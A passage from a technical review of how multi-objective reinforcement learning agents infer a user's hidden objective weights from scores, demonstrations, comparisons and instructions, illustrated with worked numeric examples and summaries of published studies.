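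In a random environment, using a policy's average return instead of the episode's actual return adds noise to the weight estimate, because returns vary between episodes. In the dialogue example, a successful conversation of eight turns has the vector return (20, −8). If the user's score is 6, then 20w − 8(1 − w) = 6, so w = 0.5. One dialogue is enough to find w, provided the agent knows whether the dialogue succeeded and the user's score follows the formula exactly. Choosing between the two styles by score alone takes hundreds of dialogues.

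Noise also makes some policies more informative than others. A's average score is 10w, and B's is 6 + w. An error of 0.5 in the average score therefore shifts the estimate of w by 0.05 if the agent plays A, but by 0.5 if it plays B. The policy that currently looks best may be a poor choice for estimating the weights.

### Successor features and forward-backward representations

Transfer learning uses the same equation under a different name. Barreto and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describe each state by a vector of features φ(s) and consider rewards of the form φ(s)·**w**. The successor features of a policy π are its expected discounted sum of features:

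ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The policy's expected return for any such reward is then ψ^π(s, a)·**w**. If the features are the rewards for the separate objectives, ψ is the expected vector return and **w** is the vector of objective weights. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that actual rewards can replace the features. Alegre and colleagues build on this connection by combining successor features with optimistic linear support, the corner-weight method for finding a set of policies.

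For a new task, the agent can estimate **w** by regressing observed rewards on the features of the states where it received them. This needs a reward for each state, not just a total for the episode, but a single episode can then provide many equations.

Behavioural foundation models have to learn their own features, because nobody has specified the objectives. A forward-backward representation learns two networks, F and B. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how often the policy with input z will later visit s′, counting later visits less and adjusting for how common s′ is in the training data. Multiplying each state's reward by this estimate and averaging over the data gives the expected return:

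Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·E[B(s′)r(s′)]

The agent uses the average E[B(s′)r(s′)] as z, in place of the weights, so estimating the task requires only a set of states with known rewards. However, the learned features don't correspond to named objectives, so z gives little information about what a user values.

### Choosing which behaviour to try during regression

In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) let the agent collect the data for this regression while it works on the task. After each reward, their method, OpTI-BFM, updates a least-squares estimate of the weights and the set of weights that remain plausible. It then picks the behaviour with the highest return under the most favourable of those weights.

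In the three-policy example, suppose the scores so far place w between 0.5 and 0.75. A could be worth up to 7.5, B up to 6.75 and C up to 5, so the agent plays A. If w is really 0.55, A scores about 5.5. From this score, the agent learns that A is worse than B and gets a good estimate of w.

Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM matched a policy chosen using 50,000 labelled states on 12 tasks with simulated walking and running bodies. LoLA improved more slowly in the same tests, but it lacked two of its usual advantages, an informed starting z and the ability to reset the environment. OpTI-BFM improved more slowly when it updated z only once per episode, although it eventually reached the same performance.

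An agent that receives one score per episode can use the same approach, with vector returns in place of state features. Rupf and colleagues prove a result implying that it cannot learn more from these scores than from the individual rewards. If each reward has independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the discounted total has variance σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …). With this noise accounted for, the individual rewards determine the weights at least as precisely as the total does, in every direction of weight space.

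They also bound the total return lost over n episodes. With d unknown numbers, accurate features and a linear reward, the loss grows no faster than d√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the successor features are inaccurate or the reward isn't linear in the features, the bound gains terms that grow at least in proportion to n, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks towards zero.

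### When regression gives the wrong weights

Regression needs a vector return for every score. If the agent can't measure the objectives in the new task, it has to use returns from the sweep, which may be out of date.

Suppose the hidden weight is 0.5, but a change in the environment has reduced A's return from (10, 0) to (6, 0). A now scores 3 and B still scores 6.5. Using the old returns, the agent calculates weights of 0.3 and 0.733. Their sum is 1.03, close enough to 1 that the error is easy to miss. After rescaling, w is 0.29, and the agent plays C for a score of 5 instead of B for 6.5. A bandit method would have chosen B because it compares the scores directly. Trying C would reveal the problem, since the estimated weights predict a score of 7.3 and it scores only 5.

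An unknown scale does little harm if the agent doesn't assume in advance that the weights sum to one. If the task doubles every score, A and B score 10 and 13. The equations then give weights of 1 and 1, which rescale to 0.5 and 0.5. An unknown constant causes more trouble. If the task adds 2 to every score, A and B score 7 and 8.5, and the same method gives w = 0.54 instead of 0.5. To estimate the constant as well, the agent needs a third policy, C, which scores 7. Solving all three equations gives the correct weights and a constant of 2. If the task adds a constant at every step, the total added depends on episode length, so the regression must include episode length as another variable.

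The network's predictions are a risky substitute for measured returns. Training that ends on the loss L^B can leave the network predicting (13, 0) for policy B instead of (7, 6), as in the earlier example. If the hidden weight is 0.6, B scores 6.6. An agent that relied on the wrong prediction would solve 13w = 6.6 and estimate the weight as 0.51. Using the average returns measured in the sweep avoids this error.

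Regression also fails if the features leave out what the task rewards. *Latent Jacobian Steer* gives an example with robots that must move objects. *BFM-Zero*'s reward-based method can't express these tasks, because its backward network receives information only about the robot's body. More data won't help, but a search by score can still find a useful behaviour if the model has one. Sikchi and colleagues' results suggest combining the two methods, using regression to find a starting point and then the actual scores to choose between nearby behaviours.

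### Which estimator to use

| Situation | Estimator | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of distinct behaviours, only scores available | Bandit over the list | At least one trial per behaviour; gives a range of weights |
| Few objectives, no list, only scores available | Bayesian optimisation over the weights | May miss narrow regions |
| Many inputs and cheap simulated episodes | CMA-ES or the cross-entropy method | Hundreds or thousands of episodes |
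| Agent can measure each episode's vector return | Regression on the measured returns | Needs enough independent returns and a linear score |
| Vector returns available only from the sweep, environment unchanged | Regression on the sweep's averages | Variation between episodes adds noise |
| Separate reward and features available at every step | Optimistic regression, as in OpTI-BFM | Features must cover what the task rewards |
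| Constant added to every score | Regression with an extra unknown | Needs one more independent policy |
| Environment changed and no vector measurements | Bandit or Bayesian optimisation | Finds a good behaviour but may not reveal the weights |
| Score may include objectives missing from training | Regression for a starting point, then search by score | Weights may not describe the user's values |

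## What scalar returns cannot reveal about the weights

Some differences between hidden weights never affect the scores, so no estimator can detect them from the scores alone. Others can be detected only after hundreds of episodes, or only under assumptions that may be false. The calculations below are original, not published results, and most use the three-policy example.

### Weights that share a best policy

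In the three-policy example, if B scores best, the hidden weight could be anywhere from 0.364 to 0.667, and searching longer doesn't narrow that range. This limit shows up as a flat top, where the best score stays the same over a range of inputs.

Yang and colleagues attribute the errors in their inferred weights to this limit and to imperfect training. More training can make the network more accurate but can't remove the flat top, because even a perfect network would have one.

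Imperfect training can also leave the true weight outside the reported range. The agent in the sweep example switches from B to A at 0.75 instead of 2/3. If the hidden weight is 0.7, A is the better policy, so inputs above 0.75 score best, and a range read off those inputs excludes the true weight. Calculating the range from the measured returns avoids this error. A scored higher than B, so 10w > 6 + w, which means w > 2/3.

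A missing behaviour causes a similar mistake. Suppose the agent never learned B and the hidden weight is 0.55. A scores 5.5 and C scores 4.5, so A wins. This doesn't mean that the weight lies in A's optimality region, which starts at 2/3, because A would have lost to B. The comparison of A with C supports only w > 0.5.

The safe procedure is therefore to use only comparisons between behaviours that the agent has tried. If behaviour i scores higher than behaviour j, then

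ω·(**v**ᵢ − **v**ⱼ) > 0,

where **v**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ are their measured vector returns. Each such inequality cuts away part of the simplex. In the fruit tree of depth 6, a fruit's optimality region depends on 63 of these inequalities, one for each rival fruit. Yang and colleagues' search ran for 15 episodes, so it tried at most 15 fruits and could establish at most 14 of the 63. Even if it found the best fruit, the ranking of its scores couldn't confirm the region.

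Inverse reinforcement learning can also fail when it assumes that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the demonstrator chooses actions in any other way, an algorithm relying on this assumption can infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies. The result covers arbitrary reward functions, where far more errors are possible than with a handful of weights.

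### How σ changes the reported weight

The truncated-Gaussian search reports a single mean, μ, even when a wide range of weights fits the scores equally well. As the earlier search examples showed, draws outside the best region push that mean away from the costlier border. For a region between borders a and b, setting the slope of J to zero gives the best mean:

μ = (a + b)/2 + σ²/(b − a) × ln(G_a/G_b)

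Here G_a and G_b are the scores lost by crossing borders a and b, respectively. The formula ignores truncation, which has almost no effect this far from the ends of the interval. For policy B, G_a is 11w − 4 and G_b is 6 − 9w, where w is the hidden weight.

| Hidden weight | Best μ, σ = 0.02 | Best μ, σ = 0.05 | Best μ, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.456 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
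| 0.6 | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.564 |

With σ = 0.1, hidden weights from 0.4 to 0.6 produce means from 0.456 to 0.564, about half the true spread. With σ = 0.02, they all produce practically the same mean, the midpoint of B's region. This mean therefore depends much more on the environment's policies than on the user's preferences.

Running the search with two values of σ will reveal the problem if the two answers differ. Someone who knows the borders and the policies' returns could also recover w by inverting the formula, but regression uses the same knowledge more directly.

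The distortion is greatest in the end regions of the interval. With a hidden weight of 0.7, A scores 7, B 6.7 and C 3. Moving μ upwards always shifts draws towards a better policy, so the best mean is 1. The same is true for every hidden weight above 2/3, including 1. A perfect search would therefore be wrong by 0.3 when the hidden weight is 0.7 and exactly right when it is 1.

This is why the single-objective targets in Yang and colleagues' tests make the method look better than it is. In the three-policy example, J is highest exactly at such a target. Target weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have been a harder test, because the same search would move towards 1 and 0.

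In practice, the search may stop well short of the maximum. At a hidden weight of 0.7, raising the mean μ from 0.9 to 1 improves the average score by only about 0.003, which is far too little to detect in noisy scores. The final mean therefore depends on the starting point, the step size and the number of episodes, and an inferred weight of 0.9 could come from a hidden weight of 0.7 or 1.

### How many episodes a comparison takes

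So far the scores have been exact. Suppose instead that each policy's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation s. After n episodes of each of two policies, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a true gap g to equal two standard errors, the agent needs

n = 8s²/g²

episodes of each policy. At a hidden weight of 0.7, A beats B by 0.3. With s = 2, the agent needs about 356 episodes of each, or 712 in total. Even then, the measured gap will fall below two standard errors half the time. To reach two standard errors in 80% of attempts, the agent needs about 720 episodes of each.

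Regression can do better if the agent knows A's vector return and the scale of the scores. A's average score is 10w, so the agent only has to distinguish an average of 7 from 6.67, the value at the border. This takes 144 episodes of A and none of B.

| Hidden weight | A's lead over B | Episodes of each policy, by comparison | Episodes of A alone, by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 8 | 3 |
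| 0.8 | 1.2 | 23 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 356 | 144 |
| 0.68 | 0.12 | 2,223 | 900 |

Regression also gives an upper limit on w. After 144 episodes of A, the estimate of w has a standard error of about 0.017, so two standard errors either side of 0.7 cover 0.667 to 0.733. Ranking A against B only narrows w to between 0.667 and 1.

B is far less informative than A, as in the earlier regression example. With B alone, it would take 14,400 episodes to show that a hidden weight of 0.7 is above 2/3.

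The comparisons that take longest also affect the score least. An agent that wrongly settles on B at a hidden weight of 0.68 loses only 0.12 per episode. The error matters only to someone who wants to know the weight itself. The simplest way to check whether noise has affected an inferred weight is to repeat the search several times and compare the results.

### Unknown scales and objectives that move together

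The 144-episode calculation fails if the scale is unknown. Suppose the task multiplies every score by a constant c. A's average is then 10cw, so an average of 7 fits both a weight of 0.7 with c = 1 and a weight of 1 with c = 0.7. More episodes of A can't distinguish between these explanations. Including B's scores determines the scale, and including C's as well allows for an unknown constant added to every score, as in the earlier regression examples. Neither problem affects a search, because multiplying all scores by a positive number or adding the same amount to each episode's score leaves their ranking unchanged.

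These are simple cases of partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data. In one kind, which closely matches the adaptation phase, the learner sees each episode and its exact total reward.

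Episode returns provably determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. First, rewards for transitions the agent can never reach could be anything. Second, the true reward could differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the start and end of an episode. In the sum of discounted rewards, each intermediate state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, so the total doesn't change. If the learner sees only which of two episodes scored higher, the scale and a constant also remain unknown.

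*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour, and extends it to continuous states and actions. The reward is again identifiable only up to potential-based shaping and changes to its values in parts of the environment that the expert never visits.

Hidden weights are easier to identify than arbitrary rewards because the agent already knows the objectives. Reward shaping makes the weights ambiguous only if the objectives themselves behave like shaping terms, as the one for moving forward in Super Mario Bros. nearly does. Its reward is the change in Mario's horizontal position, so without discounting, the total is his final position minus his starting position, which is the same for every run that reaches the flag. Among policies that always finish the stage, the weight on moving forward therefore adds the same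 amount to every score, so only policies that sometimes fail to finish provide information about it.

Scores can't distinguish weights ω from ω′ if ω·**v** = ω′·**v** for the vector return **v** of every policy. This happens when the returns on two objectives always rise and fall together. Suppose every coin in a game sits behind an enemy that Mario must eliminate, and both earn the same reward. The scores then determine the combined weight on coins and enemies but not how it divides between them. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 fit the scores as well as 0.6 and 0.

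Objectives that nearly always rise and fall together are almost as difficult. Suppose two policies have returns of (4, 10, 10) and (4, 10, 9). The difference between their scores equals the weight on the third objective. With the same standard deviation of 2, measuring this weight to within 0.1 at two standard errors takes 3,200 episodes of each policy. In a regression, the problem shows up as a large standard error on each of the two weights, even though their sum is well determined. A policy that separates the objectives, such as one that eliminates enemies but ignores coins, would solve it. If the conditioned network never learned such a policy, more episodes of the existing behaviours won't help much.

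The problem is harder when the objectives are also unknown. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) tries to recover several reward functions at once from comparisons in which people can also judge two options incomparable. Its guarantees weaken as the number of objectives increases and become vacuous above three. Yang and colleagues' agent trains on known objectives, which avoids this difficulty only if those objectives are the ones that matter to the user.

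### Scores that are not weighted sums

All these calculations assume that the score is a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, clarify when this assumption is safe. They prove that a single reward for each state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal only if a weighted sum of the objectives gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot represent the goals of maximising the worst objective, putting one objective strictly ahead of another, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

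If the new task gives a reward at each step that depends only on the state and action, and it ranks policies by the trained objectives alone, the theorem guarantees that a weighted sum of those objectives can reproduce the ranking. Some of the weights might be negative, though, and so lie outside the simplex. A person who gives one overall score at the end of an episode doesn't have to use a weighted sum. They can judge the episode by its worst feature, for example.

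Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of a robot taxi that has time to complete three rides in one neighbourhood, two in the other, or one in each, for returns of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). No linear weights select the balanced option. With weights that sum to 1, it is always worth 1, while the better of the other two is always worth at least 1.2. Suppose the user instead scores each episode by its Nash welfare, which for two objectives is the square root of the product of the returns. The balanced option then scores 1 and the others score 0. A network trained perfectly on linear weights would produce only the other two options, so the user's score would be 0 whatever weights the network was given.

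The same gap appears in larger problems. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which much of the frontier curves inwards. Q-learning with 11 linear weightings found only the extreme solutions. Pareto Q-learning found all but one solution, because it keeps track of non-dominated returns instead of weighting them. The frontier in Yang and colleagues' version of the task has no inward curves, so this weakness can't appear in their results.

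Randomising between policies doesn't always help. If the taxi serves only the first neighbourhood in 40% of episodes and only the second in the rest, its average return is (1.2, 1.2), which is better than (1, 1) on both objectives. But each episode leaves one neighbourhood without a taxi and scores 0. Peng and colleagues distinguish the average utility of individual episodes from the utility of the average return. The two are equal when the utility is linear but can differ otherwise. Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient, who cares about the outcome of their own treatment, and a commuter, who can accept an occasional slow journey if the average is good.

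This distinction also matters for a result by Siddique and colleagues, who state that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. Gini welfare sorts the returns and gives the lowest one the largest weight. With weights of 0.8 on the lower return and 0.2 on the higher, the taxi's options are worth 0.6 for (3, 0), 1 for (1, 1) and 0.4 for (0, 2). The best of the three is (1, 1), although no linear weights select it. The result is correct only if the coverage set includes random mixtures and the welfare applies to average returns. The 40–60 mixture of (3, 0) and (0, 2) is then worth 1.2. An envelope network always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so nothing leads it to produce that mixture.

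A fair choice can also depend on past rewards. In another of Siddique and colleagues' examples, the agent has already earned (10, 0) and can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Adding (0, 10) is fairer because it brings the totals to (10, 10) instead of (15, 5), even though (5, 5) is the fairer reward on its own. Yang and colleagues' network takes the current state and the weights as input, not past rewards, so it can't make this distinction unless the state records them. Siddique and colleagues trained new versions on Gini welfare, some of which also received past rewards as input. These versions had higher Gini welfare than the envelope method in all three of their test environments.

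*AETDICE* (2026) lists fairness, balance and sensitivity to risk as preferences that linear weights can't express, and notes that some smooth, concave utilities are still tractable to optimise. A designer could therefore train a conditioned policy for a different family of utilities, but would have to choose that family before training and might not be able to tell from the scores on a new task whether the choice was right.

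### Why a good score doesn't confirm the model

Suppose a user scores each episode by its worse objective. In the three-policy example, A and C score 0 and B scores 6. A search over the linear weights finds B, the best of the three, so the score gives no sign of a problem. Crossing either border of B's region lowers the score by 6 points, so the formula for the best mean gives exactly 0.515. A user with linear weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce the same answer. The agent has therefore found the right behaviour without learning whether the user adds up the objectives.

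Regression can test the model, but only with more behaviours than unknowns. Without a constant term, A's score of 0 implies ω₁ = 0 and C's implies ω₂ = 0. B should then score 0 too, but it scores 6, so the model can't fit all three scores. Adding an unknown constant brings the number of unknowns to three, and the regression then fits all three scores perfectly, with weights of 2 and 2 and a constant of −20. After rescaling, the weights look plausible at 0.5 and 0.5. But for a fourth behaviour with a return of (9, 4), the fitted model predicts a score of 2 × 9 + 2 × 4 − 20 = 6, while the user gives it 4.

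A missing objective can be harder to notice. In the restaurant example from the start, the brisk style scores 4.5 and the thorough style 4 under the driver's equal weights. Suppose the driver also values politeness, and the thorough style earns one extra point for it. The thorough style now scores 5, so the search correctly chooses it. But the agent can explain this choice only in terms of success and brevity, so it must infer a weight on success of at least 0.545. It overestimates how much the driver values success because success and politeness went together in the styles it tried. If a brisk but polite style became available, it would score 5.5, but an agent relying on the inferred weights would still prefer the thorough style.

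Average scores are misleading when the hidden weight drifts or differs between users. Suppose the weight is 0.3 in half of the episodes and 0.9 in the other half. The average scores are the same as if the weight were always 0.6, so the search chooses B, which averages 6.6. An agent that knew the weight in each episode would score 7 by playing C when it is 0.3 and 9 by playing A when it is 0.9, for an average of 8. The variation is also hard to detect while playing B, because B's expected score only changes from 6.3 to 6.9, while A's would change from 3 to 9. Occasionally running a specialist policy such as A is therefore a better test for drift than running a compromise such as B for many episodes.

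### Using inferred weights in another environment

An earlier example showed that a harmless error in the weights can become harmful when a new policy appears. The search's tendency to push μ towards 1 creates the same risk. Suppose a new environment offers A, B, C and a fourth policy, E, with a return of (9, 4). E is worth 4 + 5w. It ties with B at w = 0.5 and with A at w = 0.8, so it is the best policy between those two weights.

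The original environment couldn't distinguish a hidden weight of 0.7 from a hidden weight of 1, because A was best for both. In the new one the difference matters:

| Hidden weight | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

An agent that accepted the search's answer of 1 would play A, and lose 0.5 per episode if the hidden weight is 0.7. If the agent knows only that the weight is between 2/3 and 1, it can limit its loss by mixing policies. Over that range, A falls at most 0.67 short of the best policy, and E at most 1. Playing A in 60% of episodes and E in the rest reduces the largest possible average loss to 0.4. Better still, the agent can try both policies, since the weight is below 0.8 if E scores higher and above 0.8 if A does.

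Results on partial identifiability are much more pessimistic about transfer. Skalse and Abate consider rewards that can depend on the next state and are inferred from behaviour in one environment, then used in another. If the transition probabilities of the two environments differ even slightly, the inferred reward can be as wrong as their measure allows.

For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 for the two states average 1, as do rewards of 100 and −98, so both pairs lead to the same behaviour. If the probability of reaching the first state rises from 50% to 51%, the average becomes 0.98 under the first pair and 2.98 under the second. More extreme pairs would also fit the original behaviour, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

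An agent that infers weights for known objectives mostly avoids this problem, because it can't invent rewards of 100 and −98. If it has found the exact weights, and the user still values the same objectives in the same units, it can calculate the correct reward in any environment. The weights fail to transfer if the agent chose them from a range that fit the first environment equally well, or if they fit only because another objective was missing.

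Several environments can narrow the range, because their regions have different borders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if neither is at least as informative as the other. They suggest collecting data from several environments, since most kinds of data from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will transfer, even if the data don't determine it completely, when the environments' transition probabilities are different enough (linearly independent).

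### Reporting a set of weights

Many weights can fit the same scores, so an inference should produce a set of weights. The comparison of A and B at a hidden weight of 0.7 shows how to calculate this set. If A leads by 0.3 after 356 episodes of each policy, and two standard errors are also 0.3, the true lead is plausibly between 0 and 0.6.

If the scale of the scores is known, the lead equals 9w − 6, so w is between 0.667 and 0.733. If the scale is unknown, only the sign of the lead is informative, so w could be anywhere from 0.667 to 1. Both ranges come from the same 712 episodes and differ only because of the assumption about scale, so a report should state that assumption.

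With more objectives, each comparison removes part of the simplex, and linear programming can find the smallest and largest value of each weight in what remains. The report should include the equations or inequalities behind these ranges, because the ranges alone don't show how the weights depend on each other. In the coins and enemies example, a combined weight of 0.6 allows each weight to range from 0 to 0.6, but they can't both be 0.6.

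*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) also estimates a set, a cone of acceptable preference directions, from comparisons between episodes. Its success criterion requires every direction in the estimated set to be close to an acceptable one, but the set doesn't have to cover all the acceptable directions, so a single acceptable direction would pass. This criterion is too weak for reporting hidden weights, which requires a guarantee that the set is unlikely to leave out the true weights.

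A useful report would include:

- the set of weights, with the confidence level and the number of episodes behind it;
- the measured vector return and average score of every behaviour the agent tried;
- the units of each objective, and whether the scale of the scores and any added constant were known;
- how well the weighted sum predicted the scores of behaviours left out of the fit;
- the environment and the group of users that produced the scores.

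The set also shows whether the remaining uncertainty matters for a particular decision. If w is between 0.667 and 0.733, E is the best policy in the new environment for every weight in the set, so the set doesn't need to be narrowed further. If w could be anywhere from 0.667 to 1, either E or A could be best. Software that accepts only one weight vector can use the centre of the set, as long as the report gives the full set and explains the choice of point.

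## Other evidence when scores are not enough

If the scores fit too wide a range of weights, the agent needs another kind of evidence. A user can demonstrate the task, choose between two behaviours or describe what they want. To infer weights from this evidence, the agent has to make assumptions about how the user's weights affect their actions, choices or words.

### Demonstrations

One demonstration by someone who acts optimally can provide as much information as many scores. In the fruit tree of depth 6, a user who goes straight to their favourite fruit shows that they prefer it to all 63 others, whereas ranking the scores from 15 episodes establishes at most 14 of those comparisons. But the demonstration can't distinguish between weights that make the same fruit optimal.

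Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer weights from demonstrations with a method called Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA). They train a conditioned policy on recorded data and then keep it fixed. The demonstrations are a set of transitions, each with its state, action, reward vector and next state. PDOA approximates the probability of weights ω as

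P(ω | demonstrations) ∝ P(ω) × Πᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, ω) × exp(−δ‖**Q**(sᵢ, aᵢ, ω) − (**r**ᵢ + γ**V**(s′ᵢ, ω))‖²).

P(ω) describes how common the weights ω were in the training data. The second factor is high if the policy would choose the demonstrated actions under ω. The last factor is high if the network's value estimates under ω fit the recorded rewards. Here **V** is the estimated return from the next state, and δ is a constant. PDOA fits a Gaussian to this distribution over ω and uses its mean, rescaled to sum to one, as the policy's input.

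Lin and colleagues tested PDOA on five simulated robots with two objectives each. For each hidden weight, they usually used 128 transitions from two episodes. PDOA's average utility was close to that of policies given the true weights, and their plots show that the inferred weights closely matched the true ones. Even with 16 transitions, the method produced a good variety of behaviours. However, the demonstrations came from policies trained for particular weights, so the tests don't show how well PDOA handles human mistakes.

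PDOA can also learn from demonstrations that respect an unknown safety limit. It treats the safety cost as another objective and infers a weight for it. In the safety tests, it raised that weight by about half a standard deviation of its estimate as a precaution, which led to few violations. However, a weight can't always reproduce a limit exactly. In the three-policy example, suppose the second objective must average at least 3. The best solution is to play A and B equally often, for a return of (8.5, 3). A and B tie at the corresponding weight of 2/3, so a network that always plays one of them either breaks the limit with A or gives up 1.5 points on the first objective with B. A cautious estimate favours B.

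*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) describes dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), which trains a second network to predict the weights from demonstrations. The training data come from a multi-objective agent run under many known weights, and include deliberately imperfect demonstrations. Once trained, the second network needs only one calculation per new demonstration. On Deep Sea Treasure, a traffic task and an item-gathering task, DWPI was faster and more accurate than two earlier methods, and it kept its accuracy on imperfect demonstrations.

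This approach also cannot distinguish between weights that lead to identical behaviour. In the three-policy example, a network that minimises squared error on uniformly drawn weights would predict 0.515, the midpoint of B's region, for every perfect demonstration of B. How well the network tolerates mistakes depends on whether people's mistakes resemble those in its training data.

Lu and colleagues classify the envelope method as requiring no user queries but unable to handle imperfect demonstrations. This is misleading, because Yang and colleagues' search uses scores instead of demonstrations. If a user supplies those scores, each one is an answer to a query.

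Mistakes can even help if the agent knows how the demonstrator makes them. Suppose a demonstrator chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is its utility and β measures how consistently they choose well. In 1,000 demonstrations, they choose B 616 times, A 338 times and C 46 times. The ratios of these counts give two equations:

β(6 − 9w) = ln(616/338) ≈ 0.60

β(11w − 4) = ln(616/46) ≈ 2.59

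The solution is w ≈ 0.6 and β ≈ 1. A perfect demonstrator with the same weight would play B every time, which would show only that w is between 0.364 and 0.667. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed pattern of mistakes, so it disappears if that assumption is wrong.

### Choosing which behaviours to compare

People find it easier to compare two options than to give each a number, according to *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018). Their comparisons also tend to be more consistent over time, whereas their scores can change with their mood.

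How much the agent learns from a comparison depends on which options the user compares. In the three-policy example, a user who prefers B to A has a weight below 2/3, and one who prefers B to C has a weight above 4/11. Together, these answers place the weight between 4/11 and 2/3, the region where B is optimal. The agent would learn the same thing from seeing B score best. If the user answers without error, asking them to compare B with A or C again can't narrow this range.

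Comparing the two losing policies can. A and C tie at w = 0.5, so a user who prefers A to C has a weight between 0.5 and 0.667. To narrow the range further, the agent can offer a mixture, such as playing B in half of the episodes and C in the other half. This returns (3.5, 8) on average and ties with A when

10w = 3.5w + 8(1 − w),

at w = 0.552. If the user prefers A, the weight is above 0.552. By changing the proportions of B and C, the agent can place this threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 2/3. Comparing C with mixtures of A and B covers the range from 4/11 to 0.5. Each question can therefore roughly halve the remaining range, and five questions reduce B's region to a width of about 0.01.

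This assumes the user can notice every difference. If they can't distinguish options whose utilities differ by 0.5 or less, comparing A with the equal mixture gives no clear answer for weights within 0.034 of the threshold.

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) includes indistinguishable options in its model. Its algorithm chooses policies with linearly independent returns, whether or not the user would like them. It then uses comparisons to estimate the ratios between the policies' utilities, and solves for the weights.

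Comparisons can reveal a ratio when one option is to do nothing, for a return of zero. Suppose a user likes A exactly as much as playing B in 77% of episodes and doing nothing in the rest. Then 10w = 0.77(6 + w), so w = 0.5. Doubling all the user's utilities would double both sides, so the unknown scale that complicates regression from scores doesn't matter here. The number of questions in Shao and colleagues' method grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

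Users have to compare policies by their average results, which a single episode can misrepresent. Shao and colleagues therefore describe each policy by a few typical episodes and their probabilities. For a trip to the airport, the user might compare a subway that always takes an hour to a road that takes 40 minutes with 90% probability and three hours otherwise.

Comparisons can also guide further training if the agent hasn't yet learned the behaviour a user wants. In *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Guo (2024) ask a decision maker to compare one pair of policies per round, then use the answers to direct more training towards the preferred trade-offs. They found that asking from the start was ineffective because the first policies were too far from the frontier, so they train a reasonable set of policies first.

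### A test of demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of evidence for inferring objective weights while keeping the same conditioned policy fixed. The policy controls a simulated robot that looks for objects in houses and has five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe.

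For a demonstration, they look for the weights under which the policy is most likely to take the user's actions. For comparisons, they use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a user prefers episode 1 to episode 2 is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−ω·(**v**₁ − **v**₂))),

where **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the episodes' vector returns. They then find the weights that make the user's answers most likely. They also let users compare groups of episodes, with every episode in a group produced under the same weights. For instructions, they ask ChatGPT to turn a sentence into five weights.

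They tested all three on five scenarios, such as finding something quickly before a meeting or quietly while a child sleeps. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by human experts. The win rate is how often people preferred the behaviour produced for a scenario to behaviour produced for another, so chance is 0.5.

| Evidence | Number | Similarity | Win rate |
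|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Comparisons of two episodes | 50 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Comparisons of two episodes | 500 | 0.897 | – |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| Instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Comparing groups of episodes worked best for the same amount of viewing. The 50 comparisons of single episodes, 25 comparisons of groups of two and 10 comparisons of groups of five each involve 100 episodes in total. Groups make it easier to see how two sets of weights differ, because chance events in one episode matter less. Hwang and colleagues also process group answers differently, ruling out part of the weight simplex after each one, so grouping alone may not explain the whole gain.

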